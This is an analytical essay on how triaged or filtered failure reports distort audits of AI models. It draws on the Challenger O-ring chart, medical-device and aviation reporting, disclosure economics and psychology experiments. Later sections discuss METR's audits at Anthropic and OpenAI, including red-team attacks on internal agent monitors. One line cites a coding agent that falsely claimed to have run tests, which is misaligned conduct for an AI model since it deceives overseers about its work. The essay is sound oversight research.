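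A researcher who later suspects a cause that the codes don't cover will still find in the full database only the accounts that analysts thought worth including at the time. NASA states in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports. Its alert figures show how active the system is, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

This NASA database consists of reports of problems, so nobody could mistake it for a clean safety record. It is also a poor way to judge a particular airline, because NASA removes the names of companies as well as people. The system is designed to find hazards that affect aviation as a whole, whereas an AI auditor has to decide whether a particular model is sound.

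### The flights missing from the Challenger chart

The engineers who discussed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger left out a different kind of evidence, flights on which nothing had gone wrong. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, describes the engineers' discussion, and Cherry reprints that account in *Challenger*.

On the night of 27 January 1986, people from NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a three-hour conference call. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, and they were worried that the cold might affect the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. An important chart plotted the number of damaged O-rings against temperature for the seven previous flights on which heat had damaged O-rings in those joints.

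The points formed a U, with the most damage on the coldest flight and the next most on the warmest. The participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect, and Morton Thiokol recommended launching. The next day, hot gas leaked through a joint and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The chart omitted 16 flights without damage. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that people had left them out because they thought these flights added no information about temperature. But all 16 had launched at 66°F or above. Of the 23 flights, all four below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 0.4%.

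Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used all 23 flights to estimate how the risk changed with temperature. One of their methods was logistic regression, which assumes that each degree changes the odds of damage by the same factor. If each flight counts simply as damaged or undamaged, the best fit is:

natural log of the odds of damage = 15.04 − 0.232 × temperature in °F

By this formula, a drop of 10 degrees makes the odds of damage about 10 times as high. The probability of damage is 2% at 81°F, 23% at 70°F and 94% at 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The seven damaged flights alone could not have produced this result, because they don't show at which temperatures damage was less likely.

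The undamaged flights also show how weak evidence can add up. The one at 81°F favours the fitted temperature curve over a constant 30% chance of damage by a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. The other 15 are even weaker evidence, and five of them, at 66 to 68°F, slightly favour the constant chance. A filter with a threshold of 1.5 would have dropped all 16, but together they favour the temperature curve by about 7 to 1. All 23 flights, damaged and undamaged, favour it by about 53 to 1. These ratios somewhat overstate the evidence because the curve was fitted to the same flights.

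The statisticians then estimated that a launch at 31°F carried at least a 13% risk that a joint would fail catastrophically, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced the risk to around 2%. The 13% figure is much less certain than the general trend because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the temperature of any previous flight.

A complete chart might not have stopped the launch. Some participants already wanted to wait for warmer weather, either because of the physical evidence or because the coldest flight had suffered the most damage. Morton Thiokol acknowledged in its fax to NASA that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seal. But the reassuring U-shaped pattern depended on a single damaged ring. Cherry asks how people would have interpreted the chart if the warmest damaged flight had shown one damaged ring instead of two. The U would have disappeared, and the coldest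 flight would have stood out.

### How closely these cases resemble AI triage

In the stapler and Challenger chart cases, the record was misleadingly clean, though only a limited part of each was misleading. The other two cases mainly involved lost information.

| Case | What people could not see | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | How often some devices malfunctioned | A developer logs minor failures but doesn't publish them |
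| Patient safety | Details of low-harm reports that reviewers didn't read | A team reads only severe reports but publishes the total |
| Aviation | Full accounts of the reports that analysts didn't select | A team reads everything but keeps only codes for most reports |
| Challenger | The contrast between damaged and undamaged flights | An engineer looks for the cause of a failure using only failed trials |

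The stapler case most resembles AI triage. A small staff had too many similar reports and reasonably wanted to concentrate on more important ones, and surgeons who searched under "staplers" could easily have taken the lack of public reports as reassurance. But the FDA filtered by novelty and kept the reports it did not publish. The imagined AI team closes 950 reports a week without counting them, so nobody could release them later.

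The patient-safety system's sorting rule was the most similar to AI triage, and aviation's volume of reports was the closest, but neither field produced a clean record. Both still counted minor reports in their totals. The risk of AI triage making a safety record one-sided therefore depends more on whether minor reports stay in the record than on whether anyone reads them.

The Challenger chart is the least similar case, because it left out the successes and showed only the failures. Leaving out successes would usually make a model look worse in an AI safety record. It made the shuttle look safer only because the question was whether cold caused damage, and the missing successes were all on warmer days. An AI developer could make the same mistake when deciding whether a model is safe to use in a particular setting.

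These four cases may also make filtering look less harmful than it usually is, because somebody had kept the evidence and people could re-examine it. Where an organisation discarded its minor reports, there may be nothing left to show that its record was misleading.

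## What an auditor who knows the filter can recover

An auditor who can't see the reports a team dropped may still know the rule the team used to drop them. With that rule, the auditor can avoid being misled by the one-sided record. But finding out whether the model is sound takes more information and is sometimes impossible.

If every entry that gets past the filter favours soundness whether or not the model is sound, an auditor who knows this should keep their prior. They avoid being misled by the record, but they learn nothing from it about whether the model is sound.

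In the theory, a person who knows how often surviving signals point each way under each hypothesis can always do at least this well, if their prior is right. Compte uses this person as a benchmark for ordinary people, who lack that knowledge. An auditor who has studied a developer's triage might come close to the benchmark, but nobody has tested whether real auditors do.

### Correcting a lopsided counter

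The ordinary reasoner multiplies the prior odds by d for each step of the counter above zero. The informed reasoner also corrects for the counter's tendency to drift one way. To see how, take the earlier five-rung ladder, on which 80% of surviving signals favour soundness if the model is sound and 60% do if it is unsound. Each rung's share of the time is 4 times that of the rung below for a sound model and 1.5 times for an unsound one, so the share at position s is 4^s or 1.5^s times the share at position 0. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of finding the counter at s:

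likelihood ratio = (share at 0 if sound ÷ share at 0 if unsound) × (4 ÷ 1.5)^s

Compte calls the first factor Λ, the Greek capital lambda, and the informed reasoner uses 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.67, as d. The full rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × Λ × d^s

A sound model's counter is at 0 4.7% of the time and an unsound model's is at 0 17.1% of the time, so Λ is 0.275. The table compares the informed reasoner with an uncorrected one who uses d = 3 and in effect assumes Λ is 1. Both start 80% confident that the model is sound.

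| Position of the counter | Odds multiplied by, uncorrected | Odds multiplied by, informed | Confidence afterwards, uncorrected | Confidence afterwards, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 9 | 1.96 | 97% | 89% |
| +1 | 3 | 0.73 | 92% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 80% | 52% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 57% | 29% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 31% | 13% |

A counter on the top rung favors the model by about 2 to 1, not 9 to 1. A counter one rung above neutral is slight evidence against the model, because a sound model's counter would usually have climbed higher. A counter at neutral is fairly strong evidence against it.

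An auditor who knows the filter reads the evidence in a way that looks stranger as the evidence becomes more lopsided. If 99% of surviving signals favour soundness for a sound model and 98% do for an unsound one, the top rung has a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, which barely changes the odds that the model is sound. The rung just below it, which most people would still call favourable, halves those odds.

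Correcting for the filter can keep an auditor from approving unsound models without enabling the auditor to approve sound ones. Suppose half of 100 models are unsound, and an auditor starts at even odds and approves a release only when the odds of soundness are better than 3 to 1. An auditor who ignores the filter approves every model whose counter is on the top rung, about 38 sound models and 19 unsound ones. The informed auditor's odds never rise above 2 to 1, so that auditor approves none. If holding back a sound model counts as 1 unit of harm and approving an unsound one counts as 3, the informed auditor's mistakes total 50 units and the other's total about 70. But the informed auditor has held back all 50 sound models, as would someone who had never looked at the counter.

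Compte proves in Proposition 1 that no other way of reading the same counter gives better decisions, provided the prior is right. If the prior is somewhat off, the informed reasoner can do slightly worse in a few problems than by ignoring the counter, because the counter then seems just strong enough to override the prior but is actually too weak.

Adding rungs to the ladder would hardly raise the value of the top one. The top rung is worth 2.1 to 1 with seven rungs and can't exceed 2.25 to 1 with any number of rungs, because the counter stops at the top and keeps no record of how it got there.

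An auditor with the actual entries can do far better. A sound model's record of 100 surviving signals will typically have 80 in favour of soundness and 20 against. Each favourable entry has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6 and each unfavourable one a ratio of 0.2/0.4, so the record favours soundness by about 9,400 to 1. An unsound model's record will typically have 60 in favour and 40 against, which favours unsoundness by about 35,000 to 1. Most entries in both records are favourable, but an auditor who knows what proportion to expect from each kind of model can tell them apart.

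This works because some unfavourable entries survive. If the filter removes all of them, every record is 100% favourable and the proportions are useless. The auditor then has to look at how many entries are missing.

### Treating silence as evidence

In the example of the 100 very hard tests, the filter left an unsound model with two recorded passes and no recorded failures. An auditor who knows that the team ran 100 tests, and that it records every pass and drops every failure, can work out that the other 98 tests were failures. Each unrecorded test then has the same likelihood ratio as a failure, 0.90/0.98, so the auditor gets the same result as from the full record, 168 to 1 in favor of unsoundness.

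Compte mentions this kind of inference in a footnote. An ideal reasoner can learn from the absence of a signal, but ordinary people would usually find this evidence too weak to notice.

The calculation depends heavily on the report count. Here is what auditors should conclude from the same two confirmations if they start at even odds and believe different totals:

| Number of tests the auditor believes were run | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is sound |
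|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 for sound | 96% |
| 20 | 5.4 for sound | 84% |
| 40 | 1.02 for unsound | 50% |
| 60 | 5.6 for unsound | 15% |
| 100 | 168 for unsound | 0.6% |

An auditor who understands the filter perfectly but thinks there were only 20 tests will therefore call the model sound. If the auditor thinks there were about 40 or more, the verdict changes to unsound.

Being unsure of the total number of tests can be nearly as bad as being wrong about it. For example, an auditor might think that 20 and 100 tests are equally likely. Two confirmations are about what a sound model would produce in 20 tests, and also about what an unsound model would produce in 100. Across both possibilities, the evidence favors unsoundness by a ratio of only 1.1. The developer could remove this uncertainty by disclosing the total, which wouldn't reveal what the tests contained.

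If a team has a quota instead of a threshold, the number of reports in its record is no evidence of whether the model is sound. The imagined team that reads 50 reports a week will record 50 whether it received 1,000 or 1,200. The number it received could be good evidence. If a sound model generates 1,000 reports a week and an unsound one generates 1,200, the difference of 200 is much larger than the typical chance variation of about 30.

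However, a 20% rise in the number of users would have the same effect, and so would one bug that 200 people reported. An auditor would need to remove duplicates and compare the total with usage of the model. With a quota, the severity cut-off also changes from week to week, so a report that would enter the record in a quiet week might not make the top 50 in a busy one.

### What the auditor has to know

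To interpret gaps in the record correctly, the auditor needs to know the threshold, the number of reports, how often each result occurs under each hypothesis, and whether the filtering rule changed during the period. A mistake about any of these can seriously distort the auditor's conclusions. The table applies one mistake at a time to the 100 tests.

| What the auditor gets wrong | What the auditor concludes | What the auditor should conclude |
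|---|---|---|
| Believes there were 20 tests, when there were 100 | 5.4 to 1 for sound | 168 to 1 for unsound |
| Believes that every pass enters the record, when the team loses half of them at random (record shows 5 passes) | About even | 62 to 1 for sound |
| Believes that sound models pass 10% of the tests, when they pass 4% | 168 to 1 for unsound | 1.9 to 1 for unsound |
| Believes that the team never drops failures, when it began to do so halfway through (record shows 2 passes and 49 failures) | 2.6 to 1 for unsound | 168 to 1 for unsound |

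The second row shows an error that makes the model look worse than it is. A sound model would typically pass 10 of the tests, and with half of those passes lost, the auditor should expect 5 entries. An auditor who counts all 95 tests without entries as failures is counting the lost passes as failures too.

A developer could look up its threshold, its report count and the dates of any changes if somebody recorded them, but it can't look up the rates. To find out how often unsound models pass a test, someone has to run it on models already known to be unsound, and there may be few such models, or none that resemble the one in question. In the third row, overwhelming evidence shrank to almost nothing just because the tests were harder than the auditor thought.

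A change in the rule can also create a false trend. In the last row, the record shows 49 failures in the first 50 tests and none in the next 50, so the auditor might think the developer had fixed the problem. A false trend in the other direction appeared when Medtronic lost its exemption and its public reports of staple problems multiplied.

### Small mistakes about a filter

Even a small error about how reports were selected can mislead a careful reader. Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2023), in *Learning from Shared News*, studied people who receive some information first-hand and more from friends, a few of whom pass on only part of what they learn. Everyone in their model knows that friends share selectively, and everyone uses Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. People's beliefs can still diverge, and with plenty of information they can reach opposite extremes. This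 happens only if people are at least slightly wrong about how their friends select what to share, and if the information is of low quality.

Their model is about news and political opinion, but a calculation shows how the same two conditions could affect an auditor. Suppose a sound model passes 51% of a set of easy checks and an unsound one passes 49%, so that each result is very weak evidence. The developer runs 2,000 checks and publishes only the passes. An unsound model will typically have 980 published passes and 1,020 unpublished failures. An auditor who knows how many checks were run and that only passes were published should conclude that the evidence favors the model being unsound by about 5 to 1.

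Suppose the auditor wrongly believes that each check had a 10% chance of being cancelled. A silence could then mean either a failure or a cancelled check, so it is slightly weaker evidence of unsoundness, with a likelihood ratio of 1.033 instead of 1.041. Over 1,020 silences, that difference reverses the verdict, and the auditor concludes that the model is sound, at odds of about 340 to 1. If the pass rates had been further apart, at 70% for a sound model and 30% for an unsound one, the same mistake would not have changed the verdict.

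An inaccurate description of the filter is a particular worry for triage, because the reports that teams drop are mostly weak. An auditor who tries to make up for them by counting silences (cases with no report on record) is using the evidence that depends most on describing the filter accurately. If the description is wrong, the error grows with every silence, so more data makes it worse.

Auditors can catch a wrong description of the filter by checking whether the record is plausible under any of the hypotheses they are considering. If it isn't, they should doubt the description. If a tenth of the checks had really been cancelled, a sound model should have produced about 918 passes and an unsound one about 882. The record has 980, which would be unlikely under either hypothesis. Auditors who only compare the hypotheses with each other would miss this warning.

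### When known selection helps

Filtering doesn't always make results less informative to an auditor who knows how it was done. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the highest results from a large sample with the same number of results picked at random. They found that the highest results can be more or less informative than the random ones, depending on how chance affects the results.

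Suppose a developer runs a test ten times and publishes only the best score. Half of all models are sound, and a sound model's true ability is 1 point higher than an unsound one's. Chance adds normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An auditor who saw one random score and used the best cut-off would misjudge 31% of models. An auditor who saw the best of ten, knew about the selection and set a higher cut-off would misjudge only 19%. The best of ten is higher than a typical score but varies less, so it is a better guide to the model's ability once the auditor allows for the selection.

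An auditor who saw the same published score but mistook it for a random one instead of the best, and kept the lower cut-off, would judge more than 97% of unsound models to be sound.

Selection hurts even an auditor who knows the filter when the best result is mostly luck. Suppose chance adds an exponentially distributed amount to each score, usually a little but sometimes a lot, with an average of 1 point. An auditor who sees one random score is then wrong about 18% of the time, and one who sees only the best of ten is wrong about 31% of the time. Selection also hurt the auditor in the earlier example, where a developer tested three variants and published a pass if any passed, because almost any developer could find a pass to publish.

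These comparisons hold the number of published results fixed. When the developer has run the test ten times, the auditor would do best to see all ten scores. In the bell-shaped example, that would cut the share of mistakes to about 6%.

### What no correction can bring back

The auditor of the 100 hard tests could recover everything because every missing result was a failure and every failure carried the same weight. User reports differ from one another, so the auditor can't tell what the missing ones contained just by knowing how many there were.

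The 950 unread reports show how much this can matter. Half of them would turn out to be the model's fault if the model is sound, and 60% would if it is unsound, while the rest would be users' misunderstandings. When an auditor knows only that a report existed, the two kinds merge into one, and the likelihood ratio of the merged kind is the sum of their probabilities under one hypothesis divided by the sum under the other:

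(0.5 + 0.5) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 1

If both kinds of model generate the same number of reports, the count doesn't help an auditor tell them apart. Reading all 950 reports could have produced a likelihood ratio of around 200 million, assuming the reports were independent. An auditor who knows the threshold, the count, the rates and the history of the rule still can't recover any of that evidence, and so should keep the prior.

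Merging often destroys only part of the evidence. In the maternity ward example, staff who didn't look at the moon on quiet nights merged quiet full-moon nights with quiet ordinary ones. Under Compte's assumptions, if the moon has no effect, a year of quiet nights would typically favour the truth by about 7 to 1 when staff note the moon's phase each time, but by about 2.5 to 1 when they only count the quiet nights. Compte points out that an ideal reasoner would still reach the right answer eventually, because the merged category remains slightly informative. Reaching it would take many more nights.

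The auditor also can't identify exceptions from the count. One of the 950 reports might describe a coding agent that claimed to have run tests it never ran, which can be strong evidence even though nobody was harmed, but the auditor can only count it as another missing report. And if a report described a failure that nobody had thought of, the auditor couldn't have assigned it a rate under either hypothesis, and so couldn't have allowed for its absence.

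### How much auditors can see now

Most auditors of AI companies know much less about the filter than these examples assume. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Auditors can rarely tell from these sources whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Developers that share more usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are seldom public. These developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

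Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. An auditor in that position would get the report count and the description of the filter from the same people who did the filtering. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but this isn't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. A change to the triage threshold would be a good reason for the conclusions to lapse.

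When outsiders compile a list of incidents, they don't know how many are missing. METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, had an AI agent search public documents for incidents involving AI agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 from recent Anthropic system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI could come entirely from what each company publishes, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models cause seven times as much trouble. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

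In early 2026, METR gained access to non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot study of whether AI agents inside those companies could start operating without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the final report. But a participant could leave without METR disclosing it, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether other companies started the study and left. A company that disliked what METR was finding would have had more reason to leave, so any that left might have differed from the four that stayed.

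METR also disclosed other filters. It reported redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions, but stood by its conclusions. Readers can tell from this description that the omissions probably favoured the companies, but they can't calculate how much to correct for them.

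METR's access to Anthropic has varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the redactions removed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

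Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to publish their reasoning.

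### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first major result was about the pace of research, not incidents, so it doesn't show how much of its triage Anthropic would let an auditor see. But it is a useful example of how much a well-informed auditor can tell everyone else. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, consider the findings significant because most information about AI and its risks has come from AI companies.

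METR's staff spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, until late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

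Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. Data on internal models made that argument much harder to sustain and raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Choosing which models to release is also a filter, even if it isn't meant to hide progress.

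Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR couldn't discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

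Readers can learn from the table roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, which is more than they can usually learn from a triaged safety record. But they can't learn how strong each piece was. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions gives this some support, since a technique that speeds up research is more useful to a rival than one that failed. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. Readers can't see the evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

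They do have some information relevant to that trust. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. It disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

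Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. But Anthropic presumably knew roughly what the split was. If companies with an embarrassing split are more likely to cancel such a check, the cancellation is evidence that Anthropic's split was embarrassing. There could also be innocent reasons, such as a lack of time. Outsiders can't work out a likelihood ratio because they don't know how often companies with and without an embarrassing split cancel these checks.

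The access did allow METR to disagree with the company. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and looked at other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

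METR has tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI by attacking them. For an auditor of incidents, these tests may be more useful than METR's work on the pace of research. If testers planted known failures and counted how many a monitor caught, they would measure the filter directly. An auditor could then use the result to estimate how strongly an empty log suggests that no failures occurred.

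METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system as it was up to 21 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. If the fixes work, the monitor will catch failures it would have missed before, and the number of logged failures may rise even if the agents behave no worse.

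## Whether readers correct for missing reports in practice

An auditor who knows how reports are filtered can count a missing report as evidence. If most readers did this, developers might publish their minor failures even if no law required it, because silence would damage their reputation more than the failures. Economists made this argument about companies and salesmen in the early 1980s, and experiments have since tested whether people interpret silence this way.

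### How sceptical readers could force disclosure

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can withhold information about a product. Buyers expect that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

Suppose each developer has privately scored its model's everyday reliability from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally likely. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. At first, readers assume a silent developer has the average score, 50, so every developer with more than 50 gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones all have scores below 50, and readers lower their guess to 25. Now the developers between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. The guess falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until readers take silence to mean a score of 0.

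By this argument, almost every developer would publish its test and failure counts. This holds only if publishing has no downside, readers know the developer has these counts, and readers assume the worst if it doesn't publish them. At least one of these conditions must be false, because Kaur found exact figures for only one result across nine documents from leading developers.

### Why a believable excuse protects silence

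Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers hold back information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news.

Suppose 25 of 100 developers have no score because they never had time to work one out. The other 75 publish if their score is above some cut-off. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, so the cut-off must equal the score readers assume for a silent developer. In this example, the cut-off is 33. A third of the 75, or 25 developers, fall below it, with an average of about 17. The 25 without a score would have averaged 50, so the average for all 50 silent developers is 33, which matches the cut-off.

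If q is the share of developers without a score, the general formula is:

cut-off = 100 × √q ÷ (1 + √q)

| Developers without a score | Cut-off | Silent developers, as a share of all | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 44 | 80% | 20% |

An excuse that is true for only 1 developer in 100 therefore lets 9 others stay silent too. Readers in this example judge the silent developers correctly as a group, but they have to give a developer with a score of 5 the same credit as one that never measured anything.

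Limited review capacity is an excuse of this kind, and it is often true. The imagined team can't read 950 more reports a week. But lack of time is a better excuse for not reading reports than for not counting them, because software can count them. The excuse would also be less believable from a developer that uses an AI monitor to grade tens of thousands of tasks, as OpenAI did.

A disadvantage to publishing has a similar effect. If publishing a score helped rivals enough to set a developer back the equivalent of 10 points, developers scoring below 20 would stay silent. A developer scoring exactly 20 would gain nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 10, the average score of the silent developers. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions to METR's assessment.

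### Readers who trust silence too much

Even when senders have no excuse for staying silent, the argument fails if readers interpret silence too generously. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

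In the example with scores, suppose all developers have a score but readers assume that silent ones have 40. Every developer below 40 then stays silent. Their true average is 20, so readers overrate them by 20 points on average, and a developer that understands this has no reason to publish a score below 40.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers trusted silent senders too much when they did not get repeated feedback. Feedback would help because readers who learned the silent developers' true scores would lower their guess from 40 to 20. Developers above 20 would then start to publish, and the guess for those still silent would keep falling. Auditors of a triaged record rarely get such feedback, because nobody finds out what the closed reports would have shown.

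### Missing evidence that does not come to mind

Receivers in such a game have to work out for themselves when a sender will stay silent. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants the exact rule that filtered what they saw. In a laboratory at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six.

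Participants first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. It added numbers from the other side only when necessary to bring the total of new numbers up to three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

In one round, participants estimated the average of six numbers, and a typical participant saw only four of them: 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the average was 110. Someone who forgot about the missing numbers would answer 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group, the computer showed a 70 in place of each missing number, and the median answer was 110, so people could do the arithmetic when they saw all the numbers.

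Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for people who allowed fully for the missing numbers, to 1, for people who ignored them. The 74 participants who saw the filtered numbers averaged about 0.5, but not everyone made half the necessary correction. Across three versions of the task, with 224 participants, about 60% gave answers that best fitted either full correction or none. Among those who answered consistently from round to round, 87% did.

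A split like this could lead two auditors with the same record of the 100 very hard tests and the same description of the filter to opposite verdicts, because one remembered the 98 missing results and the other forgot them. Comparing verdicts might not help. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed participants the answers of two others who had received the same evidence, and most participants stuck to their own.

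The main difficulty seems to have been remembering the missing numbers. When Enke asked directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% of people answered correctly. In another version, 75 participants saw four randomly chosen numbers out of eight, so there was no bias to correct. They should have counted each missing number as 100, but many again averaged only the four they could see.

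A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown lowered average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. Making the calculation easier also helped, even when the missing numbers were no easier to work out. Average neglect was 0.13 when every number was either 70 or 130, and 0.22 when there were two numbers to average instead of six. People who are busy with a calculation apparently have less attention left for what is missing. An auditor working through a long system card is probably in a worse position than Enke's participants to notice missing reports.

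Feedback made no difference in Enke's task. A group of 75 did six practice tasks and learned the right answer after each pair, but neglected the missing numbers as much as before. Feedback may have helped in Jin and colleagues' game but not in Enke's task because the errors were different. In the game, receivers who trusted silence too much could improve just by trusting it less. In Enke's task, the error went up or down depending on the first guess, so participants had to understand its cause to correct it.

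Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong evidence that people fail to correct for missing results, in an investment game where they could learn from the results of others. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This may be because sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, so the visible results are better than a typical project's would be. Skilled triage could mislead readers in the same way if the team investigated and fixed problems so well that the record contained mostly successes.

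### Confidence from one side of a case

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) used legal disputes, which are closer to the arguments in a system card than laboratory numbers are. In the first experiment, 137 students read about six cases and predicted how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff. All the students read the background to each case. Some also read both sides' arguments, as the jurors had, and others read only one side's arguments or neither side's. The instructions repeatedly reminded students with partial information that the jurors had read more.

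In a further experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers. The table shows the average predictions.

| What students knew besides the background | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, written arguments | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, video |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 7.7 |

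The two one-sided groups differed by nearly 3 votes when the arguments were written and by nearly 5 when they were on video. The arguments added no facts to the background, and the other side's reply was easy to predict. Missing failure reports contain new facts, so readers of a safety record would find it harder to infer their contents.

Students who had seen only one side were also more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. With written arguments, the ranges averaged 10.4 votes for students who had seen one side and 11.1 for those who had seen both. The students who had seen one side were no more accurate in their predictions, and those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how consistent the evidence is. If so, an auditor who added the dropped reports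 to a clean record might become less sure of the verdict even as it became more accurate.

In the last experiment, asking readers one question about the missing arguments removed more than half of the bias. The 149 students each read one side of two cases, and half of them first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the two sides' readers was 2.7 votes in this group and 7.1 in the other. The students' answers to the question were reasonable: on average, they expected the other side to be only slightly weaker.

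### When weak support backfires

Some readers take account of what they haven't seen. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found that weak evidence for a prediction can make people think the prediction is less likely to come true than if they had received none. They call this the weak evidence effect. Brown University (2011) illustrates it with a bill offering a $250 tax credit to buyers of hybrid and electric cars. Hearing about such a small incentive could make people less convinced that the cars will become popular.

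Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, attribute at least part of the effect to suspicion of whoever provides the evidence. They tested this online with a game that 723 people completed. In the game, two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One wants to convince a judge that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other that it is below. Each may show the judge one stick.

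The participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show. They then played the judge, giving a number from 0 (the average is definitely below 5 inches) to 100 (definitely above). Some saw a weak stick, which was 6 inches long if it came from the contestant arguing for "above" and 4 inches long if it came from the opponent. Counting participants shown sticks of any length, 485 had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Those in this group who saw a weak stick moved against the contestant who had shown it, to an average of 35, where 50 was neutral. The other 238 participants had not expected the strongest evidence, and those who saw a weak stick stayed at 50.

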